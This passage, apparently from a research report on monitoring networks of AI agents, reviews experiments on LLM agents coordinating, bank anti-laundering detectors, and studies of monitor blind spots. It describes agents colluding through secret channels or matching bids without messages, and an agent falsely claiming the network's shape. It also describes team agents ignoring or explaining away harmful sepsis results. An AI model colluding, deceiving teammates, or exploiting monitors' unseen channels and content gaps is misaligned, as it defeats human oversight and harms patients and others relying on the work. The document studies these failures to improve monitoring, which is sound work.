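Numbering the copies removes much of this difficulty. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal. When several robots wanted the same goal, each robot's copy of the model separately named the robot that should have it. The copies' prompts gave identical facts about distances and costs, and differed only in which robot was asking. Across 8,511 conflicts, all copies named the same robot at the first attempt between 61% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B) and 99% of the time (Gemma 4 12B). Most conflicts were between two robots, and in those, random choices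 would agree half the time.

A rule that always favours the lowest number would guarantee agreement without a language model. But with each of the seven models making the choices, teams finished sooner on average than with this rule. For monitors dividing up work, a fixed rule seems safer if agreement is essential, but a model's judgement may be worth the occasional clash if some divisions are much better than others.

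Copies also fail when they assume a convention that doesn't exist. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which it is. Both players gain 10 points if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can switch on a light without penalty, or remove a wall for a 5-point penalty so that the other can see the animal. Nothing in the rules links the light to either animal, so strangers do best to remove the wall. GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time. When its prompt stated that the other player was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light.

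*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models from one family coordinate better than mixed groups, but that more reasoning doesn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. Two copies that do this will choose differently if their lists start with different options.

Newer models do much better when they can prepare. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) asked models to write complete strategies as programs and to refine them by testing each program with a copy of itself. It then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, a standard training method scored 172 points with its own partner but only 36 with a partner from another run. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 and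 191 in the same two pairings. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. Monitors that companies develop separately might therefore be able to follow compatible procedures, as long as all the developers start from the same full description of the task.

Agents could use the same ability to collude. In the bidding example from the previous section, agents 3 and 9 needed a web page that their monitors didn't record. If they ran the same model, they might arrive at matching bids from the public tender documents alone, with no channel for anyone to find. The non-signalling limit applies to agents as well as monitors, so without a message, agent 3 still couldn't learn a price limit that only agent 9's company knows.

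## Experiments: language-model agents solving network problems

The theorems describe what a network can do if its nodes follow the best possible program. Monitors built on language models may fail even with enough information and rounds, because they misread a message or follow different plans. Since 2025, several research groups have given network problems to language-model agents, whose results can be compared with what an ordinary program could achieve under the same conditions. Most of these problems are construction tasks or calculations, so the results are evidence about how well AI monitors could divide up work or pool their records, but only weak evidence about whether they would notice misconduct.

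### Five tasks among neighbours

Grötschla and colleagues based the message passing in AgentsNet on the LOCAL model. Every agent in a network is a copy of the same language model. Its prompt states its name, its neighbours' names, the total number of agents, the number of rounds and the task. After the last round, each agent gives its answer. There are five tasks:

- **Consensus:** all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
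- **Leader election:** exactly one agent declares itself leader.
- **Matching:** agents pair up until no two neighbours both lack a partner.
- **Colouring:** neighbours join different groups. The number of groups is one more than the largest number of links at any agent.
- **Vertex cover:** agents choose coordinators so that every link has one on at least one end and no coordinator is redundant.

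The 27 networks have 4, 8 or 16 agents, with nine networks of each size. Some have hubs, some have mostly local links with a few shortcuts, and some link points that are close together on a plane. For consensus and leader election, agents have 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter. For the other three tasks, they have four, five or six rounds, depending on network size. A run counts as solved only if the answers are correct across the whole network. The table shows the percentage of runs each model solved, for six of the ten models.

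| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Matching | Colouring | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 89 | 75 | 62 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 55 | 58 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 55 | 39 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 92 | 33 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 | 86 | 12 | 5 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 8 |

The theory would suggest the opposite order of difficulty. Consensus and leader election are global problems that need order D rounds, while colouring is nearly local and needs only order log* n rounds when agents have few links. But the agents had enough rounds for all five tasks, so these bounds hardly affected the results. A connected network of four agents has a diameter of at most 3, so four rounds are enough for every agent to learn the whole network. All four could then apply the same rule, such as going through the names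 alphabetically and giving each agent the first group not taken by a neighbour. Even on four-agent networks, no model did consistently well on all five tasks.

The consensus task was also easier than the version studied in theory. The agents had no initial proposals, so a group that always answered 0 would succeed without sending a message. The bound of order D applies only if some agent must have proposed the chosen value. Leader election requires messages, but the earlier method of forwarding the lowest identifier also works if agents compare names alphabetically.

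In colouring, by contrast, identical copies must make different choices, which also proved difficult in the previous section's experiments. GPT-4.1 mini is the clearest case: it scored 99% on consensus and 5% on colouring. On average, only 58% of the links in its colourings joined agents in different groups. Random choices would have averaged at least 67%, since at least three groups were always available. The copies did worse than chance, presumably because they tended to pick the same group.

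Scoring whole networks makes small error rates look large. Gemini 2.5 Pro coloured 96% of links correctly but solved only 62% of the networks. If each agent independently made the right choice 97% of the time, 16 agents would all be right 61% of the time and 100 agents only 5% of the time. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate, tested on 81 networks of 20 to 100 agents, fell steadily with size and was close to zero at 100 agents. Many individual agents may still have answered correctly. The alarm rule is equally strict when the network is in a good state, because every monitor must then stay silent.

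Grötschla and colleagues got these scores from models available in May 2025, and the best current models are much more capable.

### Crossed messages and unspoken plans

The transcripts show several ways that agents failed despite having enough information. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, an agent chose a strategy in its private reasoning and followed it without telling its neighbours.

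In one colouring run with eight copies of o4-mini, an agent called Henry asked its neighbours for their "priority number" without explaining why. Some took this as a way to decide who should choose first, and replied with numbers of their own. Two picked 17, which left a tie, and others chose their groups without waiting for the order. The agents already had distinct names, so alphabetical order would have given them a ranking without any messages.

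Outdated information caused another failure, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second round, two neighbours, Kyle and Dorothy, each told the other that they were pairing up with someone else. Both pairings fell through, but Kyle and Dorothy did not write to each other again, and at the end each reported that all its neighbours were taken.

Agents also reacted to the same information in the same way. In another run, several agents saw that too many of them had proposed Group 2, and they all moved to Group 3 simultaneously. *LoopBench* (2025), a benchmark for colouring loops, describes the general problem that deterministic agents following the same algorithm in a perfectly symmetric network keep oscillating.

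### Giving agents a known algorithm

If agents struggle to find a common strategy, giving them one should help. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested this on 15 AgentsNet-style networks of 16 agents, with 2D + 1 rounds for every task. They also ran the algorithm as an ordinary Python program, which solved every instance of colouring, matching and vertex cover, so the agents that failed at these tasks had enough rounds to succeed.

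In the colouring algorithm, each undecided agent proposes a random group that is still free, a fixed rule settles any clash with a neighbour, and the winner commits to its choice. Some agents received only plain descriptions or pseudocode of the algorithm's helper functions, such as the one that chooses a proposal. Others received an outline of the main procedure or the complete pseudocode.

Each task also had a global version, in which agents had to colour the network with only three groups, form as many pairs as possible, or find the smallest vertex cover. The table gives the average errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three models, with guidance from the same algorithm.

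| Task | No guidance | Helper functions in pseudocode | Complete pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, local | 1.99 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Colouring, global | 2.35 | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Matching, local | 1.03 | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| Matching, global | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.85 |
| Vertex cover, local | 2.74 | 3.03 | 3.48 |
| Vertex cover, global | 2.90 | 3.29 | 3.68 |

On the logarithmic error scale, 1.99 corresponds to two or three links with both ends in the same group, and 0.34 to less than one. Without guidance, the global versions had only slightly larger errors than the local ones. This small difference is further evidence that distance was not the main difficulty, although the two measures are not quite the same, except roughly for colouring.

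Giving Gemini the complete algorithm made it worse at matching and vertex cover than giving it no guidance. Plain descriptions of the helper functions worked better on those tasks, reducing the local vertex cover error to 2.21. Rachmut and colleagues conclude that language models do best with some structure and some freedom. A simpler lesson for monitoring may be to run the coordination procedure as ordinary code and use the language model only to judge records. The two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, made larger errors, and all three are well behind the current best.

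### Finding a tool several links away

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, November 2026), a more recent benchmark, gave each agent in a network a different set of software tools. One agent receives a task that requires between one and five of these tools, sometimes in sequence. It can see only its own tools and its neighbours' names, so it must send requests through the network to agents it does not know. Each agent that receives a request can use one of its tools and return the result, forward the request, or refuse. A tool's output depends on a secret key held by its owner, so other agents cannot guess it.

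The networks have between 10 and 1,000 agents, usually with about six links per agent. The paper gives the number of tasks as 140 in its design section and 160 in its introduction. Every task can be solved from every starting point. The largest diameter is nine, so a request that every agent forwards to all its neighbours reaches the whole network within nine rounds. An ordinary program could therefore always find the tools by flooding the network this way and then combine their outputs.

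The table shows the percentage of tasks that six models completed under four conditions.

| Model | Own judgement | First agent knows the routes | Forward to all neighbours | GraphHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 5.0 | 33.3 | 56.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.4 | 33.5 | 71.3 | 30.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2.5 | 33.6 | 72.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1.5 | – | 15.7 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.3 | – | 20.6 | 45.4 |
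| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.2 | – | 40.6 | 53.7 |

Agents relying on their own judgement almost always failed. A prompt urging them to cooperate raised the success rate of Qwen3.8 27B only from 5.2% to 7.8%. When the first agent knew who owned each tool and the shortest route to it, the success rate rose to about a third. (The paper's main table gives the 33.6% figure for Qwen3.8 27B, while the appendix gives it for Muse Glimmer 30B.) The agents along the route still made their own decisions and could misdirect the request.

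Giving every agent the same routes should have removed that problem, but success fell to 13.1%, 27.7% and 5.1% for the three models in that test. The instructions may have confused the agents because they described the route from the first agent rather than from the agent reading them. Agents failed at most tasks even when they knew where the tools were.

Cheng and colleagues group runs by the distance to the farthest tool required but don't report success rates for each distance, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how quickly success declines when information is farther away.

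The paper's method, GraphHarness, has two parts. Before the test, neighbours exchange summaries of who can provide what. Two rounds give each agent some knowledge of the network up to two links away, much like a condensed view of radius 2. During the test, each agent also records which neighbours have led to useful results. GraphHarness raised Qwen3.8 27B's success rate from 5.2% to 53.7%. With the second part alone, the three models tested had success rates between 17.5% and 20.6%, so the early exchange of summaries added a good deal.

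Forwarding everything to everyone still beat GraphHarness with three of the six models, and produced the highest score, 72.8%. It needs more messages, but the language model doesn't have to choose where to send a request. One agent that deliberately forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour reduced GraphHarness's success rate from 53.7% to 22.5%, and three such agents reduced it to 3.2%.

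The models are recent but fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters. Larger models might choose better routes, so the low scores do not measure what the best current agents can do.

### Agents that can message anyone

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents pool information when each can message all the others. They divided the data for each problem equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 copies of a model, and every copy had to submit the answer. The copies communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or a shared file store, for up to 100 rounds. Across 30 tasks and three models, this came to 1,620 runs.

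The tasks have three levels, based on how much communication an efficient solution needs:

- **Level I:** one agent can collect a short result from each of the others, as when finding the largest number in the data.
- **Level II:** each agent mainly needs information from the agents next to it in a sequence, as when computing running totals.
- **Level III:** any agent's data may matter to any other agent, as when sorting a list.

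DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the three models. Averaged over all team sizes, 62% of its agents submitted the right answer at level I, 35% at level II and 12% at level III. Larger teams did worse, although the amount of data per agent stayed the same.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

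Larger teams also had more data to process in total, so Liu and colleagues tested a single agent with all of it. One copy of GPT-OSS-120B solved 26.7% of the level III tasks when given a 50-agent team's data and 10% when given a 100-agent team's data, while teams of those sizes solved none. Even teams of two solved only 41% of the level III tasks, compared with 80% for one agent with all the data. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because another table in the paper gives much lower scores for GPT-OSS teams, which would make the gap larger.

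Neither distance nor bandwidth explains these failures. An agent's share of the data averaged about 312 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If all 100 agents had broadcast their shares in the first round, each would typically have read about 31,000 tokens, a quarter of what the models could take in. Every agent would then have had all the data, as the single agent did. In practice, DeepSeek's agents used 7.5% of their capacity on average.

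The single agent's decline shows that calculation was also a problem. An ordinary program would sort a list of any of these sizes without error, but the agents had no command for running code.

### Whether agents had the information

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they have learned. They cite a partial score for answers that are close to correct. At level I, DeepSeek's partial score was 88%, compared with 62% for exact answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent can come close with incomplete data. For example, an average based on 90 of 100 shares is usually near the true average.

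Their analysis of the logs suggests a more mixed explanation. The most common failure, in 37% of the runs they classified, was that an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough others. In one run with 100 agents, an agent answered after receiving data from only 28 of them. In 30% of the runs the agents submitted conflicting answers, and in 29% an agent had all the necessary data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these failures. Only the calculation errors are clearly failures to combine information that an agent already had.

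Agents also sent fewer messages to each teammate as teams grew. DeepSeek's agents sent each teammate an average of 2.8 messages in teams of two, but only 0.14 in teams of 100, or about 14 messages per agent in total. Adding a planning round before agents exchanged data raised DeepSeek's level III score with direct messages from 11.5% to 17.8%. At this level, runs in which one agent emerged to collect everything never succeeded, while a third of the other runs did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

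All three models date from 2025. Each combination ran only once, so individual scores may not be reliable. A monitor with a clear list of expected senders could avoid the most common failure, because a simple program can check whether each has reported.

### Agreement and division of labour

Agreement becomes harder when agents start from different proposals. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) studies groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents that can all message each other and must settle on one number, though none prefers any particular value. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often. Merely warning agents in the prompt that some might be faulty made agreement less likely, and adding one actually disruptive agent sharply reduced the success rate.

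Assigning tasks in advance avoids some of this difficulty. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared teams that received fixed assignments with teams that divided up the work themselves. Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 and had to write 20 pieces of a program. Some pieces depended on others, which limits how much a larger team can help. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law states that s workers can finish at most

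1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. With p = 0.9, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast, and with p = 0.2 at most 1.2 times.

Teams with fixed assignments were typically 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while teams that organised themselves were only 0.88 times as fast. Members of the self-organised teams overwrote each other's files, started pieces whose dependencies weren't ready, and spent whole rounds discussing what to do next. These teams also failed more tests along the way, with a median of 19 failures compared with 4.

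One advantage of self-organised teams was that they coped better with slow members, because other agents could take over unfinished work. In teams with fixed assignments, the slowest agent typically took 2.6 seconds longer per round than the average, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organised teams.

This suggests that an operator should assign monitors their work in advance where possible, and keep spares in case one is slow or stops responding. When no single party has authority over all the monitors, they may have to agree on the assignments themselves, which these teams did badly.

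### The tasks closest to monitoring

A few of the tasks resemble detection. In one of Silo-Bench's level I tasks, each agent holds some pieces of text, and the group must report whether any piece contains a certain pattern. If one agent finds the pattern, the answer is yes, just as one alarm is enough under the alarm rule. DeepSeek's agents were right 99.6% of the time, averaged over all team sizes and channels.

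The agents did much worse when the answer depended on how facts fit together. In a level III task, each agent holds some of the links in a network, and the group must work out how many separate pieces the network has. Only 31% of agents got this right. Monitors might similarly find it easier to detect a stolen password that appears in one record than a closed loop of handovers that shows up only when they combine many records. But in both tasks the agents knew what to look for, and nobody was trying to hide it.

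AgentsNet also produced two unplanned examples of agents checking each other. In a colouring run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent called Kayla noticed that two of its neighbours, which were linked to each other, had both chosen Group 4, and it warned them both without being asked.

In the other example, which went badly, four copies of o4-mini, all linked to one another, had to choose coordinators. Three of them had correctly worked out the shape of the network and agreed that every agent except Danielle should be a coordinator. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, announced that the only links were its own and that it should therefore be the sole coordinator. Douglas and Stephen believed this, although each one's prompt listed the other as a neighbour. Danielle rejected the claim but kept to the original plan, under which it was not a coordinator. Jeremy ended up as the only coordinator,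 so the three links between the other agents had no coordinator at either end.

Douglas and Stephen accepted a message that contradicted their own records. A language model that did the same when checking certificates could approve a false one, even if the scheme is sound.

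## Experiments: detecting misconduct from partial views

Misconduct can go unreported because the evidence lies beyond a monitor's radius, because the monitor's records omit the relevant content, or because the monitor detects the evidence but does nothing. The fixed-radius theorems cover only the first cause, since they assume that records are complete and that monitors always report what they find. Experiments can show how much each cause matters in practice. The clearest test comparing narrow and wide views comes from banking rather than AI.

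### One bank, one country or six countries

Money launderers move illicit funds through accounts at many banks, so no single bank sees the whole route. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested how much this hinders detection. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and companies, with 29 financial institutions in six countries.

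They then hid laundering schemes in the data. In a typical scheme, money starts in one account, spreads across more and more accounts at different banks, and is collected in a final account. The intermediaries at each layer keep a small share. Other schemes split cash into deposits too small to trigger reporting rules.

The researchers gave the detectors payments from one institution, one country or all six countries. They compared fixed rules, which banks commonly use, with four machine-learning models. In a further experiment, banks either added random noise to their payment data before pooling them, or kept their data and trained a shared model by exchanging only model updates. The table shows approximate results.

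| Payments in view | Method | Launderers found | Fewer false positives than one bank's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | Fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| One bank | Machine learning | About 50% or more | 40% |
| One bank | Common model, no pooled payments | Just under 70% | 40% |
| One country, with noise | Machine learning | 60% | Almost 80% |
| One country, with noise | Common model | 70% | Over 75% |
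| Six countries, with noise | Machine learning | 75% | 80% |
| Six countries, without noise | Machine learning | 80% | Over 75% |

Machine learning on data pooled across six countries found up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules at one bank. This headline result reflects a change of method as well as a wider view. Machine learning at a single bank already found about twice as many launderers as the rules did, and the wider view then raised detection from roughly 50% to 80%.

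Part of that increase may come from training rather than distance, because a detector with more data also has more examples to learn from. The arrangement with a common model and no pooled payments helps to separate the two. Each bank runs the same program on its own records, much like monitors with a small radius that share a model. These banks found almost as many launderers as the arrangements with pooled data, but they had more false positives and could miss the links between launderers at different banks. (The report's own summary credits the common model with only twice the detection rate of the rules, or about 50%, which would make pooled payments more valuable.)

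Short radius therefore explains only part of the failures in Aurora, and it mattered most for seeing how the accounts in a scheme were connected. The radius was also not a fixed number of links. A bank sees its customers' payments to and from other banks, but cannot see where the money goes next.

BIS counted individual launderers, but the alarm rule requires only one alarm in a bad state. If a scheme used ten accounts and the banks' rules caught each one independently 25% of the time, at least one account would trigger an alarm 94% of the time. An investigator starting from one suspicious account would still have to work out that nine others were involved.

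### Graph neural networks as local algorithms

The detector that found 80% of launderers was a graph neural network, a machine-learning model for data with links. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it. In each layer, every node receives its neighbours' lists and combines them with its own into a new list. After k layers, a node's list can depend only on nodes up to k links away.

Such a model is a LOCAL algorithm whose program is learned in training and whose radius is its number of layers. In 2020, Andreas Loukas proved that if the nodes have identifiers and the learned functions are powerful enough, a graph neural network can compute whatever a LOCAL algorithm can, using as many layers as the algorithm uses rounds. He also used the known bounds for short messages to show that, for many problems, the number of layers and the length of the lists can't both stay small as the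 network grows.

The impossibility results therefore apply to these detectors no matter how much data they are trained on. No three-layer graph neural network can satisfy the alarm rule for both chains and closed loops of nine or more agents. If eight payments separate the first and last accounts in a laundering scheme, the network needs at least four layers for both accounts to influence the middle account's score. Extra layers don't help a bank whose data extend only one payment beyond its own accounts.

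Detectors that give a single verdict on a whole network are an exception, because they usually combine the final lists of all nodes. This makes them central collectors, which can detect a loop from one bit per node, as an earlier section showed.

A wide view also helps only if the detector can use it. Two of Aurora's other models, a simple statistical classifier and one that looks for unusual accounts, improved little when they received payments from more countries. BIS attributes this mainly to using the same general set-up for every model, and notes that graph neural networks are designed to use the structure of a network.

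BIS's *Project Aurora* used only artificial data. A second phase, under way in July 2025, is meant to include trials in real conditions.

### Rich local records against a thin global view

Aurora gave every detector the same kinds of data about each payment. *Project Hertha*, a BIS follow-up with the Bank of England, compared detectors that saw different amounts of detail as well as different parts of the network.

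Its artificial data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each bank had full information about its own customers, including their cash and card transactions. The payment system that connects the banks had data on transfers between all of them, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers. The banks and the payment system used the same type of machine-learning model, and each flagged the 1% of accounts it ranked as riskiest.

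The banks found 44% of illicit accounts and the payment system found 39%, so the detailed local view was slightly better than the less detailed global one. Combining the two raised detection to 49%. For types of scheme that the models had not seen in training, the banks found 33%, the payment system 31%, and the two combined 41%. The payment system added most when a scheme used many accounts at many banks, and least when it used few accounts or mixed several payment methods.

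The banks thus failed because each saw only a short distance into the network, while the payment system failed because it lacked content. This suggests that in AI monitoring, a central log of who contacted whom may not replace local monitors that can read the messages.

The best way to combine the views was to send the payment system's risk scores to the banks, which learned from past cases when to rely on them. Unlike a certificate, a risk score can't be verified against a bank's own records, so the bank has to trust the payment system or learn from experience how reliable the scores are.

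The strict alarm rule would be unworkable at this scale. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, about 25 were legitimate. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were legitimate.

These rates also depended on having past examples of laundering. Models that looked for unusual behaviour without such examples found only 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for the payment system's trained model. Operators of AI agents may have few confirmed cases of misconduct to learn from, especially cases involving several companies.

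### A complete graph without its labels

A monitor can see every interaction in a network and still be unable to judge it. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for monitors that see only the shape of a cooperation graph. The graph's nodes are actions and the things they produce, such as messages, plans or test reports, and its links show which action produced or used what. Because the monitor sees no labels, it doesn't know which agent acted, what a message contained or whether the evidence for a claim was valid.

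For example, suppose one agent writes a program, another tests it, and a third reads the test report and releases the program. In a good run, the third agent reads that the program passed, then releases it. In a bad run, the third agent reads that the program failed but releases it anyway. Both runs contain the same actions and products with the same links between them, so a monitor that sees only the shape must give both the same verdict.

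The monitor therefore can't be both sound (never approving a bad state) and complete (always approving a good one). The theorem applies whenever two states have the same shape but only one has the required property. The two properties in the paper are that valid evidence supports all relevant work, and that no other available agent would do any piece of work substantially better.

Random choices don't help the monitor here, for the same reason they didn't help with the hidden channel between rival bidders. The monitor sees the whole network, so it fails only because it can't see what the messages say. The theorem doesn't restrict ordinary LOCAL monitors, whose inputs can include the full text of their agents' messages. It would apply to a monitor that could see only the pattern of traffic, perhaps because the messages were encrypted.

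Zhang and colleagues also measured what monitors can detect from partial records. Teams of three agents worked on small tasks while the researchers introduced faults, such as removing the evidence for finished work or giving work to the least capable agent. The table shows results from runs where a language model controlled the agents. The F1 score falls with both missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

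| Records available to the monitor | Work without valid evidence | Work given to the wrong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions only | 0.95 | 0 |
| Tasks and assignments only | 0 | 1.00 |
| The last 12 events, read by a language model | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Interactions, tasks and evidence together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are expected, since both faults are defined in terms of the complete record. The other rows show that a monitor can be excellent at detecting one fault and unable to detect another. The language model had only half a billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same events.

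Researchers also found in 2026 that there can be harm that no single message shows, so a monitor may judge each message correctly and still miss it. Detection therefore depends as much on what a monitor observes as on how far it sees across the network.

### Predicting failure from an agent's uncertainty

A monitor can detect some failures from very limited records. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tried to predict when a team of agents was about to fail. They call an agent "rogue" if its mistake could ruin the team's work, whether or not it has bad intentions.

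In the main experiment, agents play a detective game. In one version, one agent knows what the culprit looks like, and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. The first agent asks questions and eventually accuses someone, which ends the game. In another version, all agents know the suspects, but each has only a few facts about the culprit. Any of them can accuse someone, even if unsure.

Whenever an agent names a suspect, the monitor measures how concentrated the language model's probabilities for the next word were, without reading the conversation. A simple classifier, trained on 210 earlier games, uses this information and, optionally, the turn number to estimate the team's chance of success. If the estimate is too low, the monitor restarts the game.

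In tests on 180 new games, monitoring raised the success rate of the two-agent version by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In the other version, the gains were 4.1, 7.0 and 4.5 points. Monitoring also improved results by up to 20% for agents that had to share a stock of fish without using it up.

These monitors have radius 0, since each looks only at the agent about to act. They probably work because the agent has read messages from the rest of the team, so confusion elsewhere can make it less certain. However, a given problem may not affect the agent's uncertainty.

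The monitor can't compare an agent's claims with the facts, so an agent that is confidently wrong would give little warning, and one that deliberately deceives its team might give little too. The results also measure how often teams succeeded when they could start again, not how often the monitor recognised a failing game.

The classifier needs examples of both success and failure. Barbi and colleagues couldn't train one for two of the models on the fishing task, because those models almost never succeeded.

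### Collusion in words and in actions

Collusion is harder to judge from one agent's behaviour, because each colluder's choices may look reasonable on their own. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams with a shared goal, such as assigning software repairs or moving patients between hospitals. Each agent makes some of the choices, and a formula scores the team as a whole.

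They define collusion by its effect on this score. For a chosen threshold Δ, a group of at least two agents colludes if it coordinates its choices and

normal joint score − joint score with the group's choices ≥ Δ.

The normal score is the score the team would reach under the same procedure without collusion. This baseline matters because language-model agents often coordinate badly even when all of them are trying to help, as the previous section showed.

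An auditor can calculate the effect of the agents' actions, or ask another language model to judge whether their conversations show collusion. Nakamura and colleagues used both methods and found that neither is enough alone. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose harmless actions, a pattern the paper calls "collusion on paper". A monitor would overstate the harm if it read only the messages, and would miss the attempt if it saw only the actions.

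To test whether agents would collude without being told to, the researchers gave two members of a team a secret channel. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude. In one example message, an agent only proposed dividing up work to avoid duplication, which a reader could easily take for ordinary teamwork. When the researchers did prompt agents to pursue a hidden goal, one agent was much more explicit and suggested steering the others towards the heavy work while it played a prank on the teacher.

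The failures here come from missing content, not from a short radius. The auditor could see the whole team, and it could read the secret channel because the researchers had created that channel. Monitors of real agents might be able to do neither. If they couldn't read the channel, they would have to rely on the agents' actions, as in the earlier example of rival bidders who left messages on an unrecorded web page.

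Local monitors would then also have to combine information from distant agents. The joint score is a sum of terms that each depend on certain agents' choices. If the agents in each term are neighbours, each monitor can calculate the terms that involve its own agent, but recognising collusion requires comparing the team's total with its normal score. As with a spending limit along a chain, certificates could carry running totals of the terms, but someone would also have to establish the normal score. This extension to local monitors is an inference.

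### Agents that see a problem and do nothing

The alarm rule assumes that a monitor looks for evidence and reports what it finds. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working in a team often do neither.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if missed. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on the available data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

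Teams of the most capable model, Mythos Preview, detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Neither distance nor missing content can explain this, because the team members knew both goals and shared one workspace, where any programmer could run and edit the complete program. But in the Mythos Preview runs, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, discovered harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. Some agents blamed another part of the program, explained the problem away or ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after research on human bystanders.

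They also estimated how much of the difference between arrangements these behaviours account for. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, across the five models. The last column shows the difference that remains when comparing runs with the same record of testing, discovering and trying to fix problems.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain with the same behaviour |
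|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Allowing for testing reduces the advantage from 24.1 to 18.4 points, and adding discovery reduces it to 16.8. Adding whether anyone tried to fix the problem reduces it to 3.9. This suggests that failing to act mattered more than failing to notice, although the split depends partly on the order in which the behaviours are added.

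A safety lead is one programmer whom the manager makes responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager writes before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Only the lead and document together worked reliably across models.

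Another arrangement, which closely resembled the alarm rule, required every programmer who came across a safety concern to report it to the manager, who would decide what to do. This didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. One likely reason is that a duty to report has no effect if nobody runs the test that would reveal the problem. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap either, nor did having agents review each other's work.

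The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Teams building a news recommendation system included more misinformation than single agents did, by only 3 points for Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 for the other models. Combining the lead and the document again worked best, but testing, discovering and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. An independent ethics lead was enough to raise the ethical ratings of Opus 4.1's teams above those of a single agent.

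These agents were also busy with their own assignments, whereas a monitor's only job is to watch. A monitor with a clear duty to check one agent may behave more like the safety lead than the programmers. The risk seems greater when several monitors see the same problem and each can assume another will report it. An operator could make one monitor responsible for each type of problem.

More witnesses can still help if each remains fairly likely to act. Suppose a monitor reports a problem 90% of the time when it is the only witness. If eight monitors see the problem and decide independently, each can report only 25% of the time and the chance of at least one report is still about 90%. If they run the same model and always make the same decision, each must report 90% of the time to give the same chance.

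## Deployed systems: whether real AI monitoring fits the assumptions

The theorems assume that no monitor has the whole record. Whether this is true of a real deployment depends first on who owns the agents.

### Agent teams inside one company

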